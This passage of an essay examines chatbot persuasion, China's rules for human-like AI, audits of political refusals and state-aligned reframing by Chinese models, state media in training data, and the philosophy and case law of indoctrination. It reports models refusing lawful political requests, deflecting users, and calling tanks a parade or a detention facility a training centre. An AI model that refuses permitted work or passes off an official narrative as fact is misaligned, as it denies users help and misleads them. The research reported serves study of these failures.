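In December 2025 the government published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personality, such as AI companions. heise online's *China* reports that the draft required the services and their training data to reflect core socialist values, and the training data to embody traditional Chinese culture as well. The draft would also ban emotional manipulation and the use of misleading information to push users into "unreasonable decisions". A human would have to take over if a user spoke of suicide, and after two hours users would get a prompt to take a break.

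Five government bodies issued the final rules for anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. The rules are meant to address the risks of sustained emotional interaction with human-like AI (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). They took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Companion chatbots built on generative AI must also uphold the core socialist values under Article 4 of the 2023 Measures.

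Since March 2026, China has also required organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and it requires expert review of some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health. *China's new AI rules*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts these ethical concerns with the earlier focus on content, algorithms and data. Chinese regulators now restrict some kinds of manipulation by chatbots while still requiring chatbots to conform to the Party's values.

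### What Chinese models refuse

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested a model developed under these rules, DeepSeek-R1, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had suppressed, and in February and March 2025 they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answers.

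DeepSeek refused outright on only 12 topics (1.9%), returning an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. This happened most with legal institutions, politics and historical events. It never happened with technology or the environment, or with 20 comparison topics such as the assassination of Shinzo Abe. Counting keywords is crude, though, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words. The comparison topics were also few, and because they had nothing to do with China, they can't show how DeepSeek treats harmless Chinese subjects.

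A *paired-prompt audit* addresses the second problem by giving a chatbot versions of a request that differ only in their political subject and comparing the answers. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 political requests, all for lawful and peaceful activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) received the requests in English and refused 86.1% of those set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

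Four American models showed a smaller difference in the same direction, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Part of the caution may therefore come from something other than Chinese law, such as concern for the safety of people who organise in China.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to express an opinion, and whether the user supported or opposed the government. Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people even when the user supported the government. Similarly changing non-political requests to involve organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. Earlier research found that human censors on Chinese social media had the same priority, tolerating a good deal of criticism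 but removing posts that could mobilise people.

The models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise anyone, although when asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly distinguished them from organising 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues think companies may refuse too much because they are penalised more for letting something through than for being unhelpful. They add that ordinary safety training or the make-up of the training data could have the same result, and that their experiment can't separate these causes.

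They are similarly careful about comparing Chinese and American models. They compared the gap between the two groups' refusal rates for harmful political requests with the gap for harmful non-political ones. The difference could have been chance, and it vanished when they left out two of the American models. The strong evidence comes from how each model treats China differently from other places.

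The models gave fewer flat refusals when asked in Chinese, and the difference between China and other countries shrank by about 42 percentage points, though it did not disappear. They deflected more often, sending users to official channels or heavily qualifying the help they gave. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Qiu and colleagues may have seen so few refusals partly because they worked in Chinese. They also asked only for comments, which are less risky for a provider than help with a petition.

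### From refusing to reframing

A refusal alerts users that something is missing, so they can look elsewhere, but an answer that adopts the official account without saying so gives no such warning. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers from seven Chinese and two Western models that can describe pictures. They ran 21,708 trials, mostly with images connected to sensitive subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests. Another AI model judged each answer, which counted as "state-aligned" if it advanced the government's narrative against the documented record. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another answer called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

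Across all the models, 10.9% of answers were state-aligned and 4.1% were refusals. The state-aligned share was 16.0% for prompts in Chinese and 5.9% for prompts in English, and it was higher in Chinese for every model, including the Western ones. When a prompt named a sensitive person or event in text, 36.5% of answers were state-aligned and 25.0% were refusals. Showing a picture instead had a much weaker effect.

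The change over time was clearest in Alibaba's Qwen series, with 2,412 trials for each version:

| Model, oldest to newest | State-aligned answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Some of the increase may be unintentional, because the newer versions are somewhat larger and their typical answers are about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase. The models were small ones that anyone can download, so the results don't include the filters that a company adds to its public service.

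It is also difficult to judge which answers are state-aligned, and three human experts agreed only moderately. Compared with their majority view, the AI judge missed more than half of the state-aligned answers but was usually right about those it flagged, so the true rates may be higher. The difference between Chinese and Western models is less certain. The main judge put the rates at 12.9% for Chinese models and 4.0% for Western ones, but a second AI judge found a much smaller difference, and with only nine models it could be chance. However, Chinese models differed from Western ones mainly on sensitive images, which suggests that general differences in ability don't fully explain the gap.

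Companies must answer ordinary questions about China without harming its image, so one would expect them to shift from refusing to reframing. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the standard caused this shift. But if the trend is real, it makes the mandate more like the persuasion experiments described earlier, because a confident false description gives users something new to believe, while a refusal leaves their beliefs as they were. Counting only refusals would make the newer Qwen models look freer than the oldest one.

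### State influence without a mandate

Governments can also influence chatbots they have no legal power over. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports six studies of how state media reach models through their training data. The researchers first collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles, some of them newspaper stories based on government scripts and others from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

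They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that matched these articles. About 3.1 million documents contained matches, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text across the web, so blocking official sites would remove little of it.

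Commercial companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised the articles. When given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly in 3% to 10% of cases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

Next they tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, a small model with little Chinese in its original training, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After only 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also made it more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news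 rejected the description and referred to "people's democracy".

Commercial models' answers fit this explanation. Waight and colleagues report on the study's companion website that nine people, who did not know the purpose, compared Chinese and English answers to the same political questions and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Questions from real users gave similar results. A final study covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models answering in the local language described the government more favourably.

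The last result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study on its own has other possible explanations. People in a country with little press freedom may write favourably about their rulers out of conviction or fear, without copying state media. The Llama experiment is the most direct evidence of causation, but it used a small, old model, and developers of commercial models do much more training afterwards. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to produce text for models to learn from.

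Research on other authoritarian states covers this kind of influence more than legal mandates for chatbots. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* names Vietnam and Turkmenistan as places whose training data contain less criticism of the regime. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. It finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the available web text in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in China's Xinjiang region, because small languages have few other sources to dilute them. It also finds that Russia's state media in English cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly cover Ukraine, so a model trained on both would get a Russian view of many more subjects than a Ukrainian one.

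A chatbot trained on unfiltered Russian text would probably reproduce many official positions even without orders from a ministry. TildeOpen's developers were trying to avoid this problem.

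## What separates health messaging from indoctrination

The researchers behind a vaccine chatbot and the regulators behind China's mandate both decide in advance what users should believe, yet many people would call only the regulators' work indoctrination. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about what that word means, mostly with schoolteachers in mind. Lang, in *The DDI, ESK, and ME* (2009), mentions hundreds of papers, articles and books on the subject and complains that the problem has been discussed for too long.

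Changing someone's mind is not enough to count as indoctrination. Beddor (2023) gives the example of a person who comes in from outdoors and tells a friend that it is sunny. The friend believes it but has not been indoctrinated. Most accounts distinguish indoctrination by the content of the teaching, its method, the teacher's intention or the outcome for the pupil.

### Four accounts of indoctrination

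Antony Flew, a British philosopher, held that people can only indoctrinate others with doctrines, meaning beliefs that are false or not known to be true and that usually belong to a religious or political system. As Beddor notes, a requirement about subject matter would explain why teaching Pythagoras' theorem is not indoctrination. The usual counterexample, which appears in Ranalli's *Indoctrination* (2022), is someone who believes dogmatically that the Earth is round. If a school drilled its pupils until they refused to consider evidence against a round Earth, it would seem to have indoctrinated them with a true scientific belief. Flew's account would also imply that no vaccine chatbot could indoctrinate its users, however it treated them.

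Other philosophers define indoctrination by its method, which gets around a person's ability to reason, for example through repetition or fear. Willis Moore, who contrasted it with democratic methods of teaching, conceded that children have to accept some things on authority before they can reason about them. Indoctrination by argument is a harder problem for this account. A party school could teach its students the reasons for the official line and replies to every objection, and they might end up as closed-minded as if they had learned slogans. Chatbots persuade mainly by giving reasons, including when Costello and colleagues told them to promote conspiracy theories, so judging them by method alone would excuse too much.

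Under Ivan Snook's influential 1972 definition, teachers indoctrinate when they intend pupils to believe something whatever the evidence. This definition can be applied to chatbots without settling whether a language model has intentions, because the people who write its instructions certainly do. But a teacher who wants pupils to think for themselves can still make them dogmatic. Chatbots that have picked up an official line from state media, apparently without anyone intending it, may have a similar effect. Snook's definition would not cover this influence even if it left users unable to think critically about their government.

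Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena (2009) define indoctrination as teaching that produces closed-minded belief, which people are so emotionally invested in that they can't or won't give it up despite contrary evidence. But excellent teaching can have the same result. A pupil might learn about evolution from a careful, open-minded teacher and become dogmatic about it after years of quarrels with relatives. Witmer (2023) therefore requires that the closed-mindedness result from something systematic that the alleged indoctrinator did, and warns that this is hard to prove. Insults and moral outrage are easy to recognise as ways of ending a discussion, but otherwise an investigator has to follow the argument closely to tell whether someone keeps relying on bad reasons.

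Two later accounts place the cause of indoctrination elsewhere. Ranalli argues in *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022) that indoctrination works through "epistemically insulating content", which includes the message that it is wrong even to take the alternatives seriously. A chatbot would spread such content if it told parents that only bad parents ask questions about a vaccine, but not if it only told them the vaccine is safe. On Ranalli's account, the indoctrinated belief can be true, and the teaching need not bypass anyone's reason. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) objects to looking only at one teacher and one pupil, since several people in authority can together produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. This fits a state mandate, which binds every provider, better than any single chatbot.

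Callan and Arena's standard, closed-mindedness, comes closest to what people fear from an official ideology, which is a population that can no longer change its mind. By that standard, the conversations in the persuasion experiments look fairly harmless, since most of the effects faded and people responded to rebuttals. But the researchers did not measure closed-mindedness itself, and they could not have measured how years of exposure affect it. A health agency needs signs it can check before it launches a chatbot, so content, method and intention are more useful to it than outcome.

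### Keeping evidence from people for their own good

A chatbot can wrong its users without making them closed-minded, for instance by deciding which facts they are fit to hear. Philosophers call this *epistemic paternalism*, which means interfering with people's inquiries without their consent in order to improve their beliefs. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), Joshi traces the debate to a 1991 paper by Alvin Goldman. Goldman's main example was a judge who keeps hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from a jury, because jurors would give this evidence too much weight and reach the wrong verdict more often.

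Goldman accepted such control only where there is good reason to think that the person exercising it is an expert. He would probably let vaccine specialists run a chatbot that leaves out unverified stories of illness after vaccination, but not let a minister's press office do the same. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, set stricter conditions. The evidence must show that the interference is very likely to leave everyone affected better informed, or at least nobody worse informed, and moral and other reasons must not count against it. An agency following him would have to test what parents understood after talking to a chatbot that left things out. The HPV trial measured whether parents intended to vaccinate, not what they understood.

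Much of what a vaccine chatbot does can be justified without either philosopher's argument. Ahlstrom-Vij counts something as interference only if it limits people's freedom to find, collect and weigh information as they see fit. Summarising a study does not limit that freedom, and neither does opening with the worry that matters most to a parent, as the HPV chatbot did.

Joshi thinks that withholding evidence is risky even when experts do it, because a fact can matter to questions they have not thought of. In his example, Mustard knows Wadsworth committed a murder and wants to convince Peacock. Peacock is prejudiced against another guest, Scarlett, so Mustard hides the fact that Scarlett was seen leaving the house that night. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. But Peacock also knows about Scarlett's gambling debts and job in insurance, and would have realised, had Mustard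 shared the sighting, that Scarlett was involved in an insurance fraud. Joshi calls such side effects epistemic spillovers.

In medicine, a chatbot might leave out a rare allergic reaction to an ingredient to avoid alarming people, and one of them might be the parent of a child with that allergy. Chatbots have an advantage over leaflets here because they can ask questions. The HPV chatbot had each parent's main worry from a survey, but parents may know much more that bears on the decision.

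Joshi suggests giving people a representative summary of the evidence. The chatbot would have to make the important facts reasonably easy to find, but it would not have to mention every fact in every reply. Joshi admits that this is vague and doesn't know what to say about a fact that researchers mention only in footnote 38.

Some philosophers are more permissive. Joshi cites Stephen John, who argues that scientists may make somewhat misleading statements or withhold some findings if this helps the public accept the main conclusions of climate science. Others worry that persuasion can intrude on a person's decision even when it withholds nothing. In an example by George Tsai, a father wants his daughter to study law instead of philosophy, and overwhelms her with good reasons because he does not trust her to decide. A chatbot could intrude in the same way if it repeatedly answered a hesitant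 parent with several hundred words of accurate evidence.

### The European test

European judges have had to separate public-health teaching from indoctrination. In 1970, Denmark made sex education a compulsory part of ordinary lessons in state primary schools. Three Christian couples complained that this violated their right, under Article 2 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, to have their children taught in line with their religious and philosophical convictions. The European Court of Human Rights decided their case, *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark*, in December 1976.

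The judges held that governments may choose what schools teach, including material with religious or philosophical implications, because otherwise almost any subject could be open to objection. But schools must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and the state must not aim at indoctrination that fails to respect parents' convictions.

The judges found by six votes to one that Denmark had passed the test. Its government wanted to reduce unwanted births, abortions and sexually transmitted disease, and the judges accepted that this aim was moral as well as medical. Although they observed that in such matters "appraisals of fact easily lead on to value-judgments", they found the moral considerations very general and within what a democratic state may regard as the public interest. The lessons did not advocate any particular kind of sexual behaviour. Children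 were already hearing about sex from several sources, so the schools were mostly giving them more accurate information. Parents could still advise their children as they wished, or use subsidised private schools or home teaching. The judges contrasted the lessons with religious instruction, which spreads "tenets and not mere knowledge" and from which Danish parents could withdraw their children.

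Judge Verdross dissented. He agreed that the lessons were not indoctrination and considered the biology of reproduction morally neutral, but he argued that even objective information about sexual practices and contraception could affect a child's conscience if it came too early. He also argued that the protocol requires states to respect parents' convictions whatever the purpose of the teaching. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, had split seven to seven, and its president's casting vote went in Denmark's favour.

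Mawhinney (2025), in *Compulsory curricula and human rights*, quotes delegates from Germany, Italy and the Netherlands who, when the protocol was being drafted, wanted to stop any future government from monopolising the minds of the young as the Nazis and Fascists had done. Mawhinney therefore reads the test as a rule about choice. On this reading, a state may teach a subject, even a religion, in a one-sided way as long as parents can take their children out of the class, but only objective, critical and pluralistic teaching can be compulsory for everyone. Mawhinney thinks several British judges have been mistaken in reading the test as requiring a balanced curriculum.

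In a guide to its case law, the European Court of Human Rights summarises how it has applied the test since:

| Case | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Folgerø v. Norway* (2007) | Favoured Christianity in religion classes and allowed only partial, cumbersome exemptions | Violation |
| *Dojan v. Germany* (2011) | Made pupils attend sex education and a theatre workshop about sexual abuse | No violation |
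| *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011) | Required crucifixes in classrooms, without compulsory Christian teaching | No violation |
| *Mansur Yalçın v. Turkey* (2014) | Gave the majority's form of Islam more prominence, without a suitable exemption for Alevi families | Violation |
| *Perovy v. Russia* (2020) | Let parents hold one short religious ceremony at a school | No violation |

In *Lautsi*, the judges called a crucifix on a wall an essentially passive symbol that influences pupils less than spoken teaching does. In the Turkish case, they objected that children from the Alevi religious minority could be torn between their school and their parents' values without an adequate way to opt out. They did not object to the majority's greater prominence in itself. On this reasoning, a chatbot that argues with its users deserves more scrutiny than a poster in a clinic, and it matters a good deal whether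 people can avoid the chatbot.

The test does not directly apply to most chatbots. According to the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, a handbook on human rights and AI, the protocol's right to education covers compulsory pre-school, primary and secondary schooling, and state-run higher education. That right would probably apply to a tutoring chatbot in a state school, but an adult using a health ministry's chatbot at home could not rely on it.

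### Five marks

The philosophers' accounts and the court's cases suggest five features that help distinguish health messaging from indoctrination. First, evidence could refute the claim, as Flew's concern with doctrines and the court's contrast between tenets and knowledge imply. Second, the belief being promoted changes when the evidence does, whereas Snook's teacher wants belief regardless of the evidence. Third, users get reasons they can examine. Fourth, people who disagree get answers rather than punishment, since threats are an obvious way to make alternatives unthinkable. Fifth, the scope is narrow, partly because the drafters feared a state monopoly and partly because expertise in one field does not carry over to another.

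| Mark | The HPV chatbot | China's core-values mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence could refute the claim | Yes, through trials and safety records | Mostly not, since no finding could refute patriotism |
| The target changes with the evidence | Only if the researchers rewrite the instructions | The Party can change its line, but evidence does not oblige it to |
| Users get reasons | Yes, selected in order to persuade | Sometimes, but models also refuse, deflect or repeat official phrases |
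| Critics get answers, not punishment | Parents can argue, leave or ask elsewhere | Providers risk suspension, and users may lose access |
| The scope is narrow | One vaccine | Politics, history, culture, ethnic relations and more |

The HPV chatbot does much better, but not perfectly. Its instructions to persuade did not include an exception for new safety evidence, so whether its target would change in response to such evidence depended entirely on the researchers. A health agency would need a procedure for changing or withdrawing the instructions, and someone responsible for using it.

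### Hard cases

Suppose an agency tells its vaccine chatbot never to mention rare side effects, because frightened parents would exaggerate them. The vaccine's safety is still a question of evidence, the scope is narrow and nobody punishes doubters. But parents get a misleading set of reasons, and a truth constraint would not prevent this if everything the chatbot did say was accurate. It is worse if the chatbot changes the subject when a parent asks about a side effect. This deceives parents about a medical risk and could hurt someone. It is probably not indoctrination, since a parent who read the packet leaflet would learn what was missing and be free to reconsider. Health messaging can therefore be seriously wrong without being indoctrination, and an agency should not treat the five marks as a full code of ethics.

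Lockdown advice is harder because it involves both an empirical question (how much closing schools slows an epidemic) and a value judgement (how much lost schooling a town should accept to prevent a given number of deaths). A chatbot that simply told users that closures were right would be answering both. Under *Kjeldsen*, governments have some room here, since wanting fewer deaths is at least as general an aim as wanting fewer unwanted pregnancies. But the Danish lessons did not advocate a way of behaving, whereas lockdown advice is meant to do so.

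Joshi's worry about expertise also applies here, because pandemic policy affects education and the economy, and epidemiologists have no special authority on either. A chatbot could reasonably defend the infection figures, then set out the policy's harms to education and the economy and explain that the government had chosen between reducing infections and avoiding those harms. If a user objected that school closures harmed poorer children and the chatbot replied only with more infection figures, it would not have answered the objection.

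A chatbot that teaches that democracy is good promotes a belief that evidence cannot settle. Evidence can be relevant, such as how often democracies go to war or let people starve, but someone who values order above self-government could accept all of it and still disagree. The belief is also broad in scope. If refutable claims and narrow scope were the deciding tests, the chatbot would count as indoctrination, and so would much ordinary civics teaching.

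European human rights law gives democracy a special status. In *Kjeldsen*, the European Court of Human Rights said the Convention is meant to maintain and promote the values of a democratic society. In a German case, it also accepted compulsory secular ethics classes without exemptions. Yet Ranalli's *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* expressly allows that people can indoctrinate others with liberal democratic beliefs. A chatbot would be teaching if it presented the arguments for democracy, took a user's doubts seriously and explained what critics say, but it would be indoctrinating if it defended the same conclusion by calling those doubts shameful.

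National history mixes facts with interpretation too. The clearest recent judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), which partly concerned schools in occupied Ukraine. The Russian authorities replaced the Ukrainian curriculum in 2022. A 2023 history textbook for 16- and 17-year-olds said that a "junta" had taken power in Ukraine in 2014 and called the country an "ultra-nationalist State". Officials detained or threatened teachers who refused the new curriculum, and told parents they could lose their children for keeping them out of Russian-run schools. The judges found systematic indoctrination between February and September 2022 because pupils were learning their country's history "solely from the standpoint of the occupation authorities' interpretation". The Russian government had stopped taking part in the proceedings and offered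 no defence.

Evidence in the case also shows why subject matter remains a useful warning sign. Ukraine's education ombudsperson considered the two countries' mathematics and science curricula very similar, but worried about language, literature, history and social sciences.

Most disputes over history are less extreme. An education ministry might run a chatbot that gives a patriotic account of a colonial war. The chatbot acknowledges the massacres when users ask, but mostly describes the soldiers' courage. Going by the Turkish case, giving the majority's view more prominence is not in itself indoctrination. It would matter whether pupils could learn the other accounts and write a critical essay without losing marks. To be safe, the ministry could tell the chatbot to distinguish what the archives establish from what historians still dispute.

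The last case is a true message that a chatbot delivers covertly. Joshi considers a subliminal message that gives people a true belief but no evidence for it, which plainly fails the requirement to give reasons. The recipients are better off in one way, but they have no justification for the belief and could not defend it if challenged.

A chatbot can also give good reasons to users who don't know its purpose, as in the HPV trial. Such a chatbot could meet all five marks, but its users would still have a complaint, because people read a list of reasons differently when they know that someone chose it to change their minds. Disclosure therefore has to be a separate requirement, though a chatbot that breaches it is not necessarily indoctrinating anyone.

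### Where the marks conflict

A state can punish people who try to refute a testable claim. In 1948 the Soviet authorities made Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity the official doctrine in biology, and geneticists who rejected it lost their posts. The theory was testable and fairly narrow in scope, which made it look more like health messaging than indoctrination. The treatment of dissent was strong evidence of indoctrination, and it deserves more weight because critics who can speak freely have a chance to expose false claims and bad reasons. When they can't, a true belief may be as hard to examine as a false one.

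It also matters who is free to disagree. Under a law requiring every chatbot to call the HPV vaccine safe, users could still argue with the chatbot and get reasons in reply, but providers could not disagree without a penalty. If the evidence changed, no chatbot could legally tell users so until parliament amended the law. Although the vaccine's safety is an empirical question, the law would make mistakes about it harder to correct.

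Answering dissent can widen the scope of a chatbot's persuasion. Some parents doubt a vaccine because they distrust drug companies or their government. If the chatbot refuses to discuss this distrust, it ignores their objection, but if it does discuss it, it is soon defending the government's honesty, a much more political subject than the safety of one vaccine. It could acknowledge the distrust and point to independent evidence about the vaccine without defending the government, though some parents would find that evasive.

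When an agency reverses its advice, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it is responding to new evidence or to political pressure. Publishing the reasons for each change helps them tell the difference.

There is also some tension within the requirement to give reasons. The father in Tsai's example gives his daughter only reasons. If a parent has heard the case for vaccination and wants to think about it, the chatbot should probably stop, even if it has more good arguments and the parent is still mistaken.

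### Is the line itself political?

Sceptics doubt that any such list can be neutral. In 2023, more than 50 British Conservative MPs told the prime minister in a letter that schools were indoctrinating children with "radical and unevidenced ideologies about sex and gender". Mawhinney reports that the prime minister responded by bringing forward a review of the guidance. Supporters of the lessons saw them as ordinary education. Sonia Pavel writes in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that officials in the US state of Idaho told a teacher to take down a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here" above drawings of hands in different skin colours.

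Pavel, a political philosopher, thinks that philosophers' definitions cannot settle such disputes. Tests of method and outcome assume that people can already reason independently about what they learn, but children gain that ability through teaching they cannot yet assess. It makes little sense to ask whether seven-year-olds are open-minded enough about the flag in their classroom, since bare walls would shape them too. Pavel argues that adults are in a similar position, because a student on a one-term philosophy course cannot judge whether the right philosophers are on the reading list.

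Pavel also suspects that people apply the tests selectively. Closed-minded devotion to a religion makes them suspicious, but the same devotion to individual freedom usually doesn't. Anyone who treats the two differently is judging the content, even if they claim to be judging the procedure. They can then reject a teaching by calling it indoctrination, without explaining what children should learn instead.

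Deciding what is objective raises the same problem. Mawhinney complains that European judges, not the parents, make the final decision on whether a lesson conflicts with the parents' convictions. In the crucifix case, the judges saw no evidence that the display influenced pupils, although the parent who brought the case believed it did. A Chinese official could add that the five marks themselves express a liberal view, because they give open argument priority over social harmony.

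These points all have some merit. The marks assume that people should be able to change their minds, and a government that rejects this assumption will not find them persuasive. Few parents can evaluate a vaccine trial, so the reasons a chatbot gives them are often reasons to trust people who can. Pavel is also right that nobody can avoid the question of content. A health agency has to defend its judgement that preventing cancer is worth some pressure on parents.

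Two things can differ even when the boundary between them is blurred. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, distinguishes in principle between preparing students for independent inquiry and training them to accept unquestioned ideological tenets, but places many American schools somewhere between the two. In *Does Indoctrination Still Matter*, Hand (2025) rejects the claims that indoctrination is impossible, unavoidable or sometimes desirable, and still regards it as a distinctive vice of teaching.

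Pavel's examples are mostly classroom decorations and reading lists, where the stakes are low and reasonable people disagree. They cast little doubt on the judgment about occupied Ukraine, where officials threatened families over which school their children attended. They also don't make it hard to distinguish a chatbot that explains a vaccine trial and lets the parent close the window from one that must give the official version of a massacre or be removed from the market. Lockdown advice and patriotic history are still disputed, and a government that wants to extend its control over chatbots could start with those topics.

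## The precedent argument, premise by premise

The precedent argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who accept a public-interest belief target concede that someone other than the user may choose what the user should believe.
2. No stable line confines this concession to health.
3. Governments will use the concession to justify imposing belief targets of their own on every provider.
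4. Accepting public-interest belief targets therefore makes state mandates more likely, or harder to oppose.

Lawyers and philosophers call this kind of argument a slippery slope. In an influential 1985 article on such arguments, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the tolerable step under discussion the "instant case" and the feared later step the "danger case". Here the instant case is a vaccine chatbot, and the danger case is a law that makes every chatbot conform to an official ideology. Many textbooks treat slippery slopes as a fallacy. Schauer did not reject them, but he wrote that anyone making such a claim "must be expected to provide the necessary empirical support" (quoted in The Incidental Economist).

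### Logic, causes and excuses

The precedent argument has three possible readings. On a logical reading, anyone who approves of the vaccine chatbot cannot consistently oppose the mandate. On a causal reading, vaccine chatbots change costs, opinions or political habits in ways that make a mandate likelier, whether or not anyone is being consistent. On a rhetorical reading, censors gain an excuse, because a minister can point out that the country already uses chatbots to persuade people for their own good.

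The logical reading is the easiest to answer. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, explains that a decision commits people only to what its justification covers, and they can usually find a narrow one. He imagines American judges deciding whether a government may ban racial insults. If they allow the ban because insults add little to rational debate, they may have to allow bans on swearing and flag burning too. They could avoid this by giving a reason that applies only to bigoted insults. Similarly, a supporter of vaccine chatbots can say that health agencies may argue for well-supported medical claims through a chatbot that people are free to ignore. That reason doesn't justify compelling anyone, or promoting patriotism. But a supporter who says that experts may decide what is good for people to believe will find the mandate harder to oppose.

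But people may still slide down a slope after someone has shown them where to draw the line, which is partly why the philosopher Hugh LaFollette concentrates on causal versions of the slippery slope argument in *Living on a Slippery Slope*. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision that someone likes materially raises the probability that *other people* will later make a decision they oppose. The danger therefore depends on whether voters, judges and legislators will draw the line in the right place, even if a careful thinker could. The later decision need not be inevitable or even likely, as Rizzo and Whitman (2003) also stress in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*.

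Excuses also matter because they can change what other people do. Volokh points out that laws often outlast the debates that led to them, so later advocates can claim that a law stands for a much broader principle. Some people will see red-light cameras as a way to enforce traffic law, while others will conclude that the government may record everything that happens in public. Similarly, a minister could cite a vaccine chatbot as proof that the state may correct false beliefs, without mentioning that the chatbot's claims were well supported and that nobody had to use it.

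How useful an excuse is depends on whom the government has to convince. China's government issued its rules without this excuse. A minister in a democracy might need to win over a few undecided legislators, and a familiar example could help. But giving up vaccine chatbots would remove only one example, and the minister could still use others, such as the safety rules that stop chatbots from explaining how to make bombs.

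### What people concede

One objection to the first premise is that people made this concession long before chatbots existed. Schools, doctors and health leaflets all try to give people beliefs that someone else has chosen. Critics raised a similar worry when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed policies that steer people towards better choices without removing any options. They warned that these policies would lead to harsher ones. In Cato Unbound (2010), Thaler mocked this worry as "nudgephobia", a fear of being gently nudged down a slope while standing on a flat surface, and said that some people with it also fear "obtaining reliable medical advice when sick".

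An argument that rules out vaccine chatbots may also rule out leaflets. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, turns this kind of problem into a general objection to slippery-slope arguments, which depend on people being bad at making distinctions and sticking to them. If people are, they will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and should perhaps avoid using any. Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*, reject this conclusion on conceptual and empirical grounds. Still, anyone who opposes vaccine chatbots as a dangerous precedent ought to explain why decades of vaccine leaflets were not one.

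They could reply that a chatbot can do things a leaflet can't. It answers each objection as the parent raises it, and it may hide its purpose, as the HPV chatbot did. People who accept hidden persuasion by chatbots are accepting something they did not accept from leaflets. This is a good reason to object to secrecy, but a much weaker reason to object to a chatbot that opens by saying the health ministry runs it and wants parents to vaccinate.

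The premise also blurs the difference between persuading and commanding, since only a mandate takes away providers' freedom to disagree. James Madison, later US president, made a famous precedent argument against a proposed tax to support Christian ministers. He wrote that an authority that could make a citizen pay three pence to one religious establishment could make the citizen conform to any other "in all cases whatsoever".

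Volokh thinks the strength of Madison's argument depended on what principle the public would have taken from the tax. If people had concluded that the government may use any religious coercion that improves morals, Madison was right to worry. The danger was smaller if they had concluded only that it may collect a modest tax and share it fairly among Christian groups. But the tax was compulsory under either principle, so a vaccine chatbot that people can ignore is a weaker precedent for compulsion than the tax was.

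A law requiring every chatbot to say that the HPV vaccine is safe would be much closer to the tax. The burden on providers would be small and the message would be true, but legislators would have established that they can dictate what private chatbots tell their users. So the first premise is much more convincing for health mandates than for voluntary health chatbots.

### Whether a line around health would hold

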